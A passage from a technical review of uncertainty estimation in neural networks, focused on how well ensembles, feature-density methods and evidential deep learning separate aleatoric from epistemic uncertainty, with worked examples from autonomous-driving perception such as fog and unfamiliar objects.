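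Li and colleagues found similar errors in 14 networks trained on ImageNet, which they tested on three collections of unfamiliar images. They set the alarm threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed as familiar. With the highest class probability as the score, 66.5% of the unfamiliar images passed too. The networks also had trouble distinguishing photographs of unknown classes from familiar photographs that fit more than one label, with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

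These scores come from the outputs of single networks, so they reflect total uncertainty. An epistemic estimate should avoid confusing ambiguous photographs with changed data, because the mutual information is zero when ensemble members agree on a mixture of labels. Confident mistakes are a more serious problem for the claim that epistemic estimates detect changed data, because the estimate is low whenever every member makes the same one.

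### Ambiguous digits and unfamiliar clothes

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) showed that the entropy of a single network's output can confuse ambiguous images with unfamiliar ones. They added handwritten digits with several plausible readings to MNIST, called the mixture *Dirty-MNIST*, trained networks on it and tested them on pictures of clothing. Entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones. For clothing, it ranged from low to high, so no threshold could separate clothing from digits.

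In the earlier calculations, the two-member ensemble had the same total entropy for both images, but its epistemic estimate was higher for the image with predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 than for the one where both members gave 0.5. Either member on its own has a lower entropy for the first image, so its entropy ranks the two images in the wrong order for epistemic uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues prove more generally that if two inputs have about the same total entropy and one has a clearly higher mutual information, at least one member must have a lower entropy for that input.

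Their remedy uses a single network with a separate measure for each kind of uncertainty. After training, they take the features $z$ that the last convolutional layer computes for each training image and fit one Gaussian distribution per class. For a new image, they compute the density

$$
q(z) = \sum_y q(z \mid y)\, q(y)
$$

where $q(y)$ is the share of class $y$ in the training data. A low density means that few training images had similar features, and it serves as a high epistemic estimate. The entropy of the softmax output is the aleatoric estimate, but only when the density is high. Mukhoti and colleagues consider aleatoric uncertainty meaningful only for inputs like the training data. Their version of the shift claim therefore doesn't require the aleatoric estimate to stay constant on unfamiliar images, because the user is supposed to ignore it there.

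The method fails if the network gives unfamiliar images the same features as familiar ones, as happened with the dogs and cats. This is *feature collapse*. To prevent it, Mukhoti and colleagues want distances between features to stay in proportion to distances between images:

$$
K_L\, d(x_1,x_2) \le d(z_1,z_2) \le K_U\, d(x_1,x_2)
$$

The lower limit keeps different images apart, and the upper limit stops small changes in an image from having large effects. To encourage both, a network can limit how much each layer stretches its input and use residual connections, which carry a layer's input forward unchanged. On Dirty-MNIST, a network with both techniques separated digits from clothing, but two older designs without them did not.

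The density measure was also useful for choosing images to label from a pool of 1,000 clear and 60,000 ambiguous digits. A network trained on images selected by density reached 70% accuracy with 240 labelled images, while one trained on images selected by entropy peaked at about 50%, presumably because many of those images were ambiguous. Selecting by an ensemble's mutual information also worked well, which supports the usual interpretation of mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

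On ordinary photographs, separating the two uncertainties mattered less. These are the AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10:

| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, single network | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| Feature density, single network | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Total entropy, ensemble of five | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |
| Mutual information, ensemble of five | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

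The ensemble's total entropy did better than its mutual information on two of the three datasets. Mukhoti and colleagues' explanation is that curated datasets contain few ambiguous images, so high total entropy usually means the image is unfamiliar. If they are right, these benchmarks understate how useful a separate epistemic estimate would be on a dark road, where many familiar objects are ambiguous.

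### How the density measure has fared

*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the test with ambiguous digits and questions the conditions for the density measure. It finds that a network without residual connections or limits on stretching can also separate familiar from unfamiliar images if the density comes from an intermediate layer. The last layers of such a network may therefore discard information that earlier layers still contain.

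*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) reports that constraints on feature distances do not effectively improve out-of-distribution detection, and Gillis and Trappenberg caution that single-network epistemic estimates depend on the architecture and training. Both cite work by Postels and colleagues, so they are not independent confirmations. For road scenes, *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR Scene Semantic Segmentation* (2024) warns that density values vary so much that the method can be inconsistent between datasets. An alarm threshold set on one dataset might therefore not work on another, as with the 2017 depth estimates, and AUROC does not measure this.

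Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, a software package for estimating uncertainty, provide a recent comparison. "Near" images show classes that resemble the familiar ones, and "far" images are more clearly different:

| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Feature density | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
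| Dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |

The density measure still does well on CIFAR-10, but on near images for ImageNet it does much worse than an ordinary network. One possible reason is that Hofman and colleagues only fine-tuned a network already trained on ImageNet, which may have left less opportunity to shape its features. Density also no longer had a clear advantage in choosing images to label. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy averaged 0.814 over the labelling rounds, compared with 0.794 for random choice and 0.819 for the same method's aleatoric estimate.

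Li and colleagues object in principle to using density to detect unfamiliar images, because it measures only how common an image is among familiar ones. The probability that an image is unfamiliar also depends on how common such images are among unfamiliar ones. Suppose a feature has a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, centered on 0 for familiar images and on 2 for unfamiliar ones. The values 2 and -2 have the same density among familiar images. But values near 2 are about seven times as common among unfamiliar images as among familiar ones, while values near -2 are about 400 times as common among familiar images.

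They found a related effect in the features of an ImageNet network, where detection of unfamiliar images improved as they deliberately made the fitted Gaussians describe the familiar images less well. In another experiment, keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis method by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best directions for one collection made detection worse on others. The objection is sound, but a car's designers can't compute the probability that Li and colleagues would prefer, because they don't know which unfamiliar objects the car will meet.

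### Why more data can make the warning weaker

Li and colleagues also argue that a better epistemic estimate would not solve the problem. As a network is trained on more familiar data, the uncertainty about its weights shrinks toward zero. In the limit, the epistemic estimate would be zero for every input, including unfamiliar ones, so even a perfect measure of uncertainty about the weights would not measure unfamiliarity.

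One experiment took the features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and added a final layer that classified aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. The Laplace approximation supplied samples of that layer's weights. With more training data, the samples became more alike and detection got worse, approaching that of a single network with fixed weights.

The argument applies less well to flexible networks. Enough points between 0 and 1 determine a straight line's value at 10, but a flexible curve can still take almost any value there, however many points it is fitted to. A single layer on top of fixed features is closer to the straight line. In a full ensemble, the features also differ between members, so their disagreement far from the training data need not vanish. In Kendall and Gal's results on indoor images, epistemic uncertainty fell with more training data for depth but not for segmentation.

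A change to the aeroplane example shows when disagreement does work as a warning. Suppose the members also compute a feature for wings, which is zero for every cat and dog. The training data do not constrain its weight, so the weight may keep its random starting value, which could be 1 in one member and -1 in the other. If the aeroplane has a value of 5 on this feature, and the other features add 1 to its score for "dog", the total scores are 6 and -4. The members then give "dog" probabilities of 0.998 and 0.018, and the epistemic estimate is 0.92 bits out of a maximum of 1.

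Whether the networks disagree about the aeroplane depends on whether they compute a feature that reveals it and whether training lets that feature's weight differ between networks. Many training methods push unused weights towards zero, which would reduce the disagreement. Still, the example supports a narrower version of the shift claim, that disagreement rises when a shift moves inputs far along directions that the training data did not constrain.

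The comparison by Hofman and colleagues partly fits this. On ImageNet, the ensemble's advantage over a single network was 0.041 for far images and only 0.006 for near ones. On CIFAR-10, the advantage was larger for near images (0.029) than for far ones (0.016), although the far figure is about as large as the variation between runs. Even the best methods they compared misranked almost one in five pairs of familiar and unfamiliar ImageNet images.

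Hofman and colleagues also show the expected pattern in a stream of data, using a set of decision trees that keeps learning as new examples arrive. When the inputs changed abruptly, the epistemic estimate rose sharply, then fell as the trees learned about the new region. The aleatoric estimate stayed high because the labels there were noisy. Checking which estimate falls with further learning is a good way to distinguish the two, but a car's perception network usually has fixed weights while the car is driving, so an engineer would see only the initial rise.

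### Larger networks and training on outliers

Larger networks learn more varied features, so they might solve the aeroplane problem by recognising more of the world. To test the limits of this approach, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector could do. Even with features from their largest network, pretrained on images from across the internet, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points short of perfect. Practical methods did worse. With the highest class probability as the score, the largest network wrongly accepted as familiar 56% of the photographs of unknown ImageNet classes and 48% of a collection of textures.

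Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, but their classifier was linear and used only features from near the end of the network. A more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses, and the results for ambiguous digits suggest that earlier layers may contain useful information.

Another remedy is *outlier exposure*, which trains the network to give every class the same probability on a separate set of unfamiliar images (outliers). When Li and colleagues tried this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it improved detection for most new classes but not for handwritten digits, which looked very different from the outliers.

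It also lowered accuracy on familiar classes by more than 10% under covariate shift, in tests that included simulated fog and snow as well as other photo collections. This could be a bad trade-off for a car, because the network would become better at flagging strange objects but worse at recognising pedestrians in bad weather.

Li and colleagues also added a class for "anything else". They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The extra class works if designers can predict what the network will encounter, and Li and colleagues name autonomous driving as a case where designers can't.

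### Fog as both a shift and a sensor limit

Li and colleagues' distinction between recognising and flagging an image matters most for covariate shifts. If a network trained in clear weather recognises pedestrians equally well in light fog, its epistemic uncertainty about them is low even though the fog is new, so a low estimate would be correct. An estimate that rose with every change in the weather would detect shift without measuring what the network doesn't know.

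Researchers disagree about whether fog causes aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. In *MUAD*, a set of 10,413 simulated road images, Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022) classify weather absent from the training data as a source of aleatoric uncertainty and new objects as a source of epistemic uncertainty. Feng and colleagues also list fog, rain and night under aleatoric uncertainty. But weather absent from the training data is a dataset shift, so on the usual reading it should raise the epistemic estimate. Corbière's example of a snowy road, described earlier, follows that reading.

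Distance helps to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in fog. In the usual physical model, the contrast of an object at distance $d$ is multiplied by $e^{-\beta d}$, where $\beta$ is larger in thicker fog. With $\beta = 0.02$ per metre, a pedestrian keeps 82% of their contrast at 10 metres, 37% at 50 metres and 5% at 150 metres.

In fog, an image of a pedestrian 10 metres away still contains almost everything needed to recognise them. If a network trained in clear weather is uncertain about that pedestrian, training it on foggy images should help, so the uncertainty is mostly epistemic. At 150 metres, the remaining contrast may be weaker than the camera's noise. More foggy training images cannot restore that contrast, so the uncertainty is mostly aleatoric. A single foggy image can therefore produce both kinds of uncertainty.

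An experiment could measure how much of the ensemble's uncertainty in fog is epistemic by training a second ensemble on foggy images and comparing the two ensembles' uncertainty at each distance. The drop in uncertainty would approximate the epistemic part, and the first ensemble's epistemic estimate should match it. Most of the remaining uncertainty would be aleatoric, apart from any errors the second ensemble's members still shared.

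The first ensemble's aleatoric estimate may also be too low, because its variance heads were not trained on errors caused by fog and may predict too little variance for the pedestrian at 150 metres. The network can learn how much fog limits the camera only from foggy examples, and once the training data include enough of them, fog is no longer a distribution shift.

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) trains detectors only on clear daytime scenes, which also dominate the large driving datasets, and tests them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. It attributes the resulting loss of accuracy entirely to the shift in conditions. This overstates the shift's effect, because a detector trained on foggy scenes would also miss some distant pedestrians in fog. Only a comparison with such a detector would show how much of the loss comes from the shift.

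### What the weather and location tests measured

To test the shift claim in bad weather, a study has to report how much each estimate rises. Franchi and colleagues instead give one uncertainty score for each method. They trained segmentation networks in normal weather without certain classes, such as deer and bicycles, and then measured how well the score detected these objects. These are the AUROCs for one network design:

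| Method | Clear | Medium fog, rain or snow | Heavy fog, rain or snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.862 | 0.635 | 0.602 |
| Dropout | 0.844 | 0.751 | 0.686 |
| Ensemble | 0.871 | 0.654 | 0.610 |

The ensemble was only slightly better than a single network in all conditions, and in heavy weather neither was much better than chance. One likely reason is that the familiar parts of the scene also became uncertain, so a deer no longer stood out. The weather also hides the deer.

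However, even a perfect epistemic estimate could do worse at finding the deer in this test. The training data contained neither fog nor deer, so the estimate might correctly be high for the whole image. The car can use a single number to detect that something is unfamiliar, but not to decide whether to look for an obstacle or slow down for the weather.

Franchi and colleagues' depth results come closer to comparing the two kinds of uncertainty, because they include both a variance head alone and an ensemble of three networks with variance heads. The score measures how well the uncertainty ranks the errors, and zero is ideal. For absolute errors, the ensemble's score was 7% better in normal weather and 32% better in heavy weather, as expected if disagreement became more useful under shift. For relative errors, its advantage shrank from 26% to 11%. Whether adding disagreement helps more in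 bad weather therefore depends on how the errors are measured.

Two more recent studies used Cityscapes images with simulated rain and fog. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) compares several methods but scores only one uncertainty estimate per method, and *Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses a single entropy measure. The 2025 study counts a pixel as uncertain if its entropy is above the median for that image, so about half the pixels in every image count as uncertain, in clear weather and in thick fog. Its scores therefore can't show whether uncertainty rose overall.

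Changes of location provide more direct evidence about the two estimates. The epistemic estimate changed when Kahl and colleagues moved from game images to real streets, and when Kendall and Gal moved from streets to rooms in segmentation. The aleatoric estimate also changed in both cases, as it did when the ImageNet photographs were damaged.

Some new places also resemble the training data more than others. The plain detector that Feng and colleagues trained on American roads lost only 3.5 points of average precision on KITTI, a tenth of its loss on Lyft. A good epistemic estimate would distinguish the mild shift from the severe one, but we can't tell from their scores for the combined prediction whether theirs did.

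An epistemic estimate that rises for an unfamiliar object may also rise for its familiar surroundings. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification for Bird's Eye View Segmentation*, studied networks that combine images from several cameras into a map of the road seen from above. They found that familiar areas of the map next to an unfamiliar object often had high epistemic estimates, which caused false alarms. They reduced the problem by changing how much pixels in those areas count in training. A false alarm in the lane beside an unfamiliar vehicle could make a car stop unnecessarily.

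## Evidential, large and pretrained networks

*Evidential deep learning* avoids the repeated runs that make ensembles and dropout slow. The network outputs a distribution over possible predictions, which gives both estimates in a single run. But the epistemic estimate may depend more on a training setting than on how much data the network has learned from. Ensembles of large networks have a related problem, because their members tend to agree more as the networks grow, sometimes even when data are scarce.

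### A distribution from a single run

In classification, the output is usually a *Dirichlet distribution* over the class probabilities, which has one positive parameter per class. Suppose the network outputs $\alpha_1$ for "pedestrian" and $\alpha_2$ for "sign", with total $A$. The average probability of a pedestrian is $p = \alpha_1/A$, and the variance around it is $p(1-p)/(A+1)$, so for a given $p$, a larger total means a narrower distribution. Each parameter is usually 1 plus a number that works like a count of past examples, which is why people call that number "evidence".

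The entropy decomposition still applies, with an average over the distribution instead of over ensemble members. These are some results in bits:

| Parameters (pedestrian, sign) | Average probability of "pedestrian" | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.721 | 0.279 |
| 50, 50 | 0.50 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 10, 2 | 0.83 | 0.595 | 0.055 |
| 91, 11 | 0.89 | 0.486 | 0.007 |

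An ordinary classifier would output one half in both of the first two cases. An evidential network can output 1 and 1 if it has learned nothing about such shapes, and 50 and 50 if it has learned that half of them are pedestrians. Training it to do this is hard because each training image comes with one label and no information about how certain the network should be.

### What the loss rewards

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that the usual losses give a network no reason to report its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Many evidential methods take an ordinary loss $L_1$ and average it over the distribution $Q$ that the network outputs:

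$$
L_2(Q,y) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\left[L_1(\theta,y)\right]
$$

Here $\theta$ is a possible set of class probabilities. For common losses, which are convex, this average is never lower than the loss of the average prediction. For example, if $Q$ puts all its weight on a probability of 0.5, the logarithmic loss is 1 bit. If $Q$ is split evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, the loss is 2.32 bits for one and 0.32 for the other, an average of 1.32. The network therefore gets the lowest loss when $Q$ puts all its weight on one prediction, whether the network was trained on ten coin tosses or a million.

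To prevent this, most methods add a penalty for narrow distributions, with a weight $\lambda$ that the engineer chooses. Bengs and colleagues object that $\lambda$ then determines how uncertain the network appears. Unlike an ordinary Bayesian prior, the penalty applies to every training example, so its influence does not fade as data accumulate. With a fair coin, a narrow distribution lowers the loss only slightly, so the best output may be wide even when the probability of heads is known exactly.

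They tested the argument by simulating between 10 and 100,000 coin tosses. When $\lambda$ was zero or tiny, the best distribution was a single point even after only 10 tosses. Larger values gave wider distributions, as expected.

But the simulation does not support the claim that the penalty's influence persists. With $\lambda = 10$, the entropy of the distribution fell from 8.19 bits after 1,000 tosses to 6.53 after 10,000 and 4.87 after 100,000. Each drop of 1.66 bits means the distribution narrowed by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, as uncertainty about a coin should with ten times as many tosses. The simulation seems to have applied the penalty once to the whole dataset. If the penalty were applied to every example, the number of tosses would cancel out of the formula.

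### Whether the estimate shrinks with more data

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found an error in two of the three proofs by Bengs and colleagues, which treat the entropy of a single-point distribution as zero instead of minus infinity. One of those theorems, about small values of $\lambda$, does not survive the correction. Shen and colleagues replaced the other with a stronger result. For a widely used family of evidential losses, the best parameters for class $c$ are

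$$
\alpha_c = 1 + \frac{p(c \mid x)}{\lambda}
$$

The number of training examples does not appear in this formula. If 90% of the scenes behind an image contain a pedestrian, the best parameters are 10 and 2 with $\lambda = 0.1$, and 91 and 11 with $\lambda = 0.01$ (the last two rows of the table). For the same data, the first setting gives an epistemic estimate about eight times as high as the second. It also gives a higher aleatoric estimate, 0.595 bits compared with 0.486, although the true value is 0.469.

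The formula describes a network that fits its target perfectly, so real networks could behave differently. Shen and colleagues therefore trained evidential networks on datasets of different sizes. Accuracy rose with more data, but the epistemic estimates stayed almost constant. In Kendall and Gal's depth experiment, by contrast, the epistemic estimates from dropout fell as the training data grew.

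Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compared the width of the distribution with a reference measure of how much an ordinary network's predictions depend on the particular training examples. To obtain this measure, they drew 100 new training sets of each size (100, 500 and 1,000 examples) from an artificial two-class problem and trained an ordinary network on each set.

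Without a penalty, the evidential network's distribution was far too narrow. Adding a penalty widened it, but it still differed from the reference, especially where there were no training examples. Varying $\lambda$ between 0.001 and 0.5 did not remove the difference. Jürgens and colleagues explain that the penalty fixes a total amount of uncertainty for the training set, an "uncertainty budget" unrelated to how much the network has yet to learn.

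They also tested a loss that averages the predictions and then compares the average with the label. With this loss, repeated runs on the same data could give very different widths, because the loss cannot distinguish between parameters that give the same average, such as 1 and 1 or 50 and 50 in the table.

The reference leaves out bias, but an evidential network that doesn't match even this partial reference can't be relied on to measure how much epistemic uncertainty there is.

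### Why people still use evidential networks

Many tasks only require ranking inputs by uncertainty. For example, to send the 5% most uncertain images to a human, an engineer has to know which images those are, but not how uncertain each one is. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that this explains why evidential networks do well at out-of-distribution detection.

The more specific explanation from Shen and colleagues is that training pushes the total $A$ up on familiar images, and it often stays lower on unfamiliar ones. Existing energy-based detectors rely on nearly the same signal, the overall size of the class scores. In tests on CIFAR-10, lowering $\lambda$ always improved detection, down to 0.0001. At that setting the target total is about 10,000, so the epistemic estimate for a familiar image should be almost zero however little data the network was trained on. Tuning $\lambda$ for the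 best AUROC would therefore make the estimate less informative about missing data.

Despite this limitation, *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which predicts clicks on ranked items, uses evidential learning as a practical heuristic rather than an exact measure of epistemic uncertainty. It relies on the penalty and early stopping to keep the distribution from collapsing to a point. This heuristic is reasonable for ranking, but not for deciding whether a car needs a better image or a better model, because $\lambda$ changes both uncertainty estimates.

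Newer versions also address other faults. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) points out that when a network assigns no evidence to any class, the training signal vanishes, so the network cannot learn from the examples it most needs. In *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026), Ni, Houssineau and colleagues accept that evidential losses lack a sound link to epistemic uncertainty. Their replacement uses possibility theory, which rates how plausible each prediction is without requiring the ratings to sum to one. It matched or outperformed comparable single-run methods, but its loss still includes a per-example penalty with an adjustable weight, so a good benchmark score does not establish whether the new uncertainty estimate is the right size.

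Shen and colleagues instead train several networks on random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. Its epistemic estimate fell with more data, and its detection results were among the best, particularly on CIFAR-100. Training takes more computation, but the final network still needs only one run per image. However, it can only reproduce the spread of the original networks' predictions, which may be too small if those networks are large.

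### When larger networks disagree less

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, expected epistemic estimates to fall with more data and to rise with network size, because a network with more weights can fit the same data in more ways. They tested both expectations on simple networks with two hidden layers, using ensembles of ten networks and 30 dropout runs.

On MNIST, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell with more data, as expected, but it also fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks with few training images, where it should have been highest. Fellaji and Pennerath call this region the "epistemic uncertainty hole". With fewer than about 1,000 training images, the estimate from an ensemble of ten ResNet18 networks unexpectedly rose as data was added.

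The hole also affected the detection of unfamiliar images. For large simple networks trained on little CIFAR-10 data, the AUROC for detecting images of house numbers was below 0.5, so the epistemic estimate was usually higher on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones. The same happened with small networks trained on plenty of data, and a lack of disagreement in large networks cannot explain that result.

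The training schedule may have further lowered the estimate of epistemic uncertainty when data was scarce. The simple networks made 200 passes over CIFAR-10 regardless of how many images they had, so those with few images received far fewer updates. Networks that have barely learned anything can agree because all their outputs are vague. The schedule would not explain why the estimate also fell as network size increased with the amount of data fixed.

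For a fixed training set, the larger networks were more accurate, so some of the decrease in the estimate could reflect a real reduction in epistemic uncertainty. The evidence that the estimate is too low is strongest where errors remain common but the networks' predictions hardly differ.

### Is one wide network already an ensemble?

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes that a wide network already averages over many smaller networks inside it. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, and its members would differ less from one another than the smaller networks do, because averaging reduces variation.

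Suppose single networks give "pedestrian" a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chance. A large ensemble of them has an epistemic estimate of 0.531 bits. Now suppose each member is the average of 16 such networks. The standard deviation between members drops from 0.4 to 0.1, the epistemic estimate falls to about 0.03 bits, and the aleatoric estimate rises from 0.469 to about 0.97 bits. The underlying networks have not improved, but nearly all of their disagreement now counts as noise in the data.

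Kirsch demonstrated this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The epistemic estimates were highest when Kirsch treated each network as a separate ensemble member. When Kirsch averaged the networks in groups and compared the groups, the estimates shrank as the groups grew, and were lowest with two groups of 12. The AUROC for detecting house numbers also fell, but slowly.

The argument is certain for explicit groups but only a hypothesis for wide networks. Some internal averaging is plausible, because each layer sums signals from many units and many vision networks average their features over the whole image. On MNIST, Kirsch found that ensembles of wider networks had lower epistemic estimates at similar accuracy. The lower estimates did not make the ranking worse, since the AUROC for detecting images of clothing rose slightly with width.

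Kirsch also cites theory about infinitely wide networks, taking it to mean that all random initializations lead to the same predictions. That holds only under extra conditions, such as the networks starting with the same outputs. Young's linear models, for example, still disagreed somewhat on new inputs. Kirsch calls the connection speculative.

### Recovering the smaller networks

If a wide network contains many smaller ones, it should be possible to separate them. Kirsch trained ten *masks* on one wide MNIST network, each of which keeps some of the network's weights and ignores the rest. The training favoured masks that differed as much as possible while still classifying the digits well. The resulting sub-networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width.

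This supports the hypothesis less than it appears to, because the masks were trained to differ. The sub-networks were also worse at detecting unfamiliar images by total entropy than the original network on its own.

For large pretrained networks, Kirsch used a simpler method that needs no training. These networks normally average their features over the image before classifying it. Kirsch skips that step to get a separate prediction for each tile of the image, and uses the disagreement between tiles as the epistemic estimate. With ResNet-type networks on new ImageNet photographs, the largest set of tiles ranked predictions by accuracy better than the original network's entropy did, but its calibration was worse. Rescaling the class scores helped the original network most. Kirsch describes the results as "mixed but promising".

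Tiles can also disagree for reasons unrelated to missing training data. If one tile shows a pedestrian's head and another shows the parked car in front, the network should predict different things for them, even if its training data covers both objects well. On street images, this estimate would probably reflect occlusion and clutter.

### A limit in the arithmetic

Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, found that a small ensemble of confident networks cannot have a large epistemic share. Suppose one of two members is certain of "pedestrian" and the other gives "sign" a probability of 0.1, so the average probability of "sign" is 0.05. The aleatoric estimate is 0.234 bits and the epistemic estimate is 0.052. Ten members would give the same average if nine were certain of "pedestrian" and one were split evenly,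 but the aleatoric estimate would then be 0.100 bits and the epistemic estimate 0.186. Larger networks tend to be more confident, so this limit affects them more often.

Christensen and colleagues trained ensembles and dropout networks of four sizes from scratch, from 4 million to 41 million weights. As the networks grew, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20%. The larger networks were better at detecting classes left out of training, although the aleatoric estimate often worked better for this than the epistemic one. Adding members to an ensemble raised the epistemic share, even after a correction for the bias of small ensembles. They say the limit is only one cause of the shrinking estimates.

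Ensembles of smaller networks can also agree too much, so size is not the only cause. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found very low estimates of epistemic uncertainty in ordinary-sized graph neural networks. Under covariate shift, the networks' errors grew, but an ensemble improved the log-likelihood by less than 3%.

### Perception systems with a shared backbone

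Many perception systems use a *backbone*, a large pretrained network that turns the image into features, and a smaller part that performs the task. Training several backbones takes a lot of compute, so engineers often build an ensemble from copies of one. If the backbone produces the same features for a motorised tricycle as for a van, every ensemble member that keeps those features receives the same misleading input. Fine-tuning can make the copies differ, but the epistemic estimates from de Jong and colleagues' fine-tuned ensemble were still very small.

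*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) found that random differences in training contribute more to epistemic uncertainty than the choice of training examples does, and that ensembles capture this larger part. But one of its tests used a pretrained language model with a new, randomly initialised output layer, so the random differences came only from fine-tuning and exclude any uncertainty about what the model learned in pretraining. Young notes that ensembles can represent a proper posterior if each member starts from weights drawn from the prior and training stays anchored to that start, but copies of one backbone do not meet this condition.

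The most direct measurements come from language models. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) trained small models together for part of their training and then separately. The longer the models trained together, the less they disagreed, and this decline followed a regular curve. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that ensembles made by fine-tuning one model miss additional errors, beyond those that even separately trained models share.

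Their results for separately trained models are more encouraging. In public model families, increasing the number of parameters tenfold reduced disagreement by 24% to 37%, and the error that remained after combining the models by an estimated 42% to 53%. Disagreement therefore accounted for a growing share of what the models had yet to learn. The falling share in image networks is consistent with this, because the total there includes the members' average entropy, which can be high for ambiguous images. The 42% to 53% estimate depends on how unpredictable text is, which nobody knows exactly.

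Ensembles of language models also became more competitive with a single model of the same total parameter count as that count grew. If vision networks behave the same way, an engineer with the resources for one very large backbone could instead train several smaller ones separately and lose little accuracy. Their disagreement would then include uncertainty about the features themselves.

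## Is a division into two kinds the right one?

Most of the failures described so far could come from the estimators. Ensemble members may agree too much, and variance heads may include the network's own errors in their noise estimates. Better methods could correct both problems. A more basic objection is that the division itself is not fixed, because whether an uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the engineer's choices.

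This objection is older than Kendall and Gal's work. The engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen made it in 2009 in "Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?". *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof et al., 2025), a post on a machine-learning conference's blog, summarizes their conclusion that the modeller chooses the label, and that its purpose is to tell others which uncertainties the modeller intends to reduce.

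### One camera or two

Suppose a road sign comes in two sizes, 0.6 m and 0.9 m wide, and trees hide its post and surroundings. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a small sign 20 m away is 1,000 × 0.6/20 = 30 pixels wide, and so is a large sign 30 m away. If both cases are equally common, even a perfect network can only assign equal probability to 20 m and 30 m, which gives a standard deviation of 5 m. Training on millions more single images would not reduce this uncertainty, so it is aleatoric.

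If a second camera is mounted half a metre to the side, the sign appears in a different position in the second image, shifted by 25 pixels if it is 20 m away and by about 17 pixels if it is 30 m away. Even if the network measures this shift with an error of half a pixel, the distance is uncertain by only 0.4 m at 20 m and 0.9 m at 30 m. The second camera therefore removes most of an uncertainty that is irreducible under the usual definition.

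The definition still holds if we read it strictly, because the input $x$ has changed from one image to two. But an engineer choosing which sensors to buy can reduce the 5 m, so the word "irreducible" would mislead them.

The input is harder to define when the car is moving. After the car has driven 5 metres towards the sign, the first camera alone is enough to determine whether the sign is small or large, because a small sign would now be 40 pixels wide and a large one 36. At 15 metres per second, this takes a third of a second. The uncertainty is therefore aleatoric for a decision that the car has to make immediately, but epistemic for a planner that can wait a few frames.

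Kirchhof and colleagues make the same point about a chatbot that can ask its user another question. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen treat the uncertainty in such sequences as epistemic until the modeller decides to stop collecting information, and as aleatoric afterwards.

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the choice of model as well as the choice of input. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a model with more hidden variables can explain what a simpler one treats as noise. The standard example is a coin toss. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, and concludes that the distinction is unambiguous only within one model of analysis.

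*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as a decision about where to stop refining the model. It also adds a third category, *ontological* uncertainty, about whether the model's variables and categories are adequate. For example, a detector whose only classes are car, pedestrian and cyclist has no correct label for a motorised tricycle. Neither more images with the same three labels nor a better camera would fix this.

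### Definitions that give opposite answers

Kirchhof and colleagues list nine approaches to defining the two uncertainties or replacing them, and argue that some contradict each other. In their main example, a network has learned enough about an input to rule out all but two possibilities. In terms of the dark shape behind the parked car, either such images always show a pedestrian or they never do, and the network considers both equally plausible. The epistemic uncertainty then depends on the definition:

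- If it means disagreement between the plausible models, it is 1 bit, the highest possible value for two classes.
- If it means the number of plausible models, it is close to zero, because only two are left.
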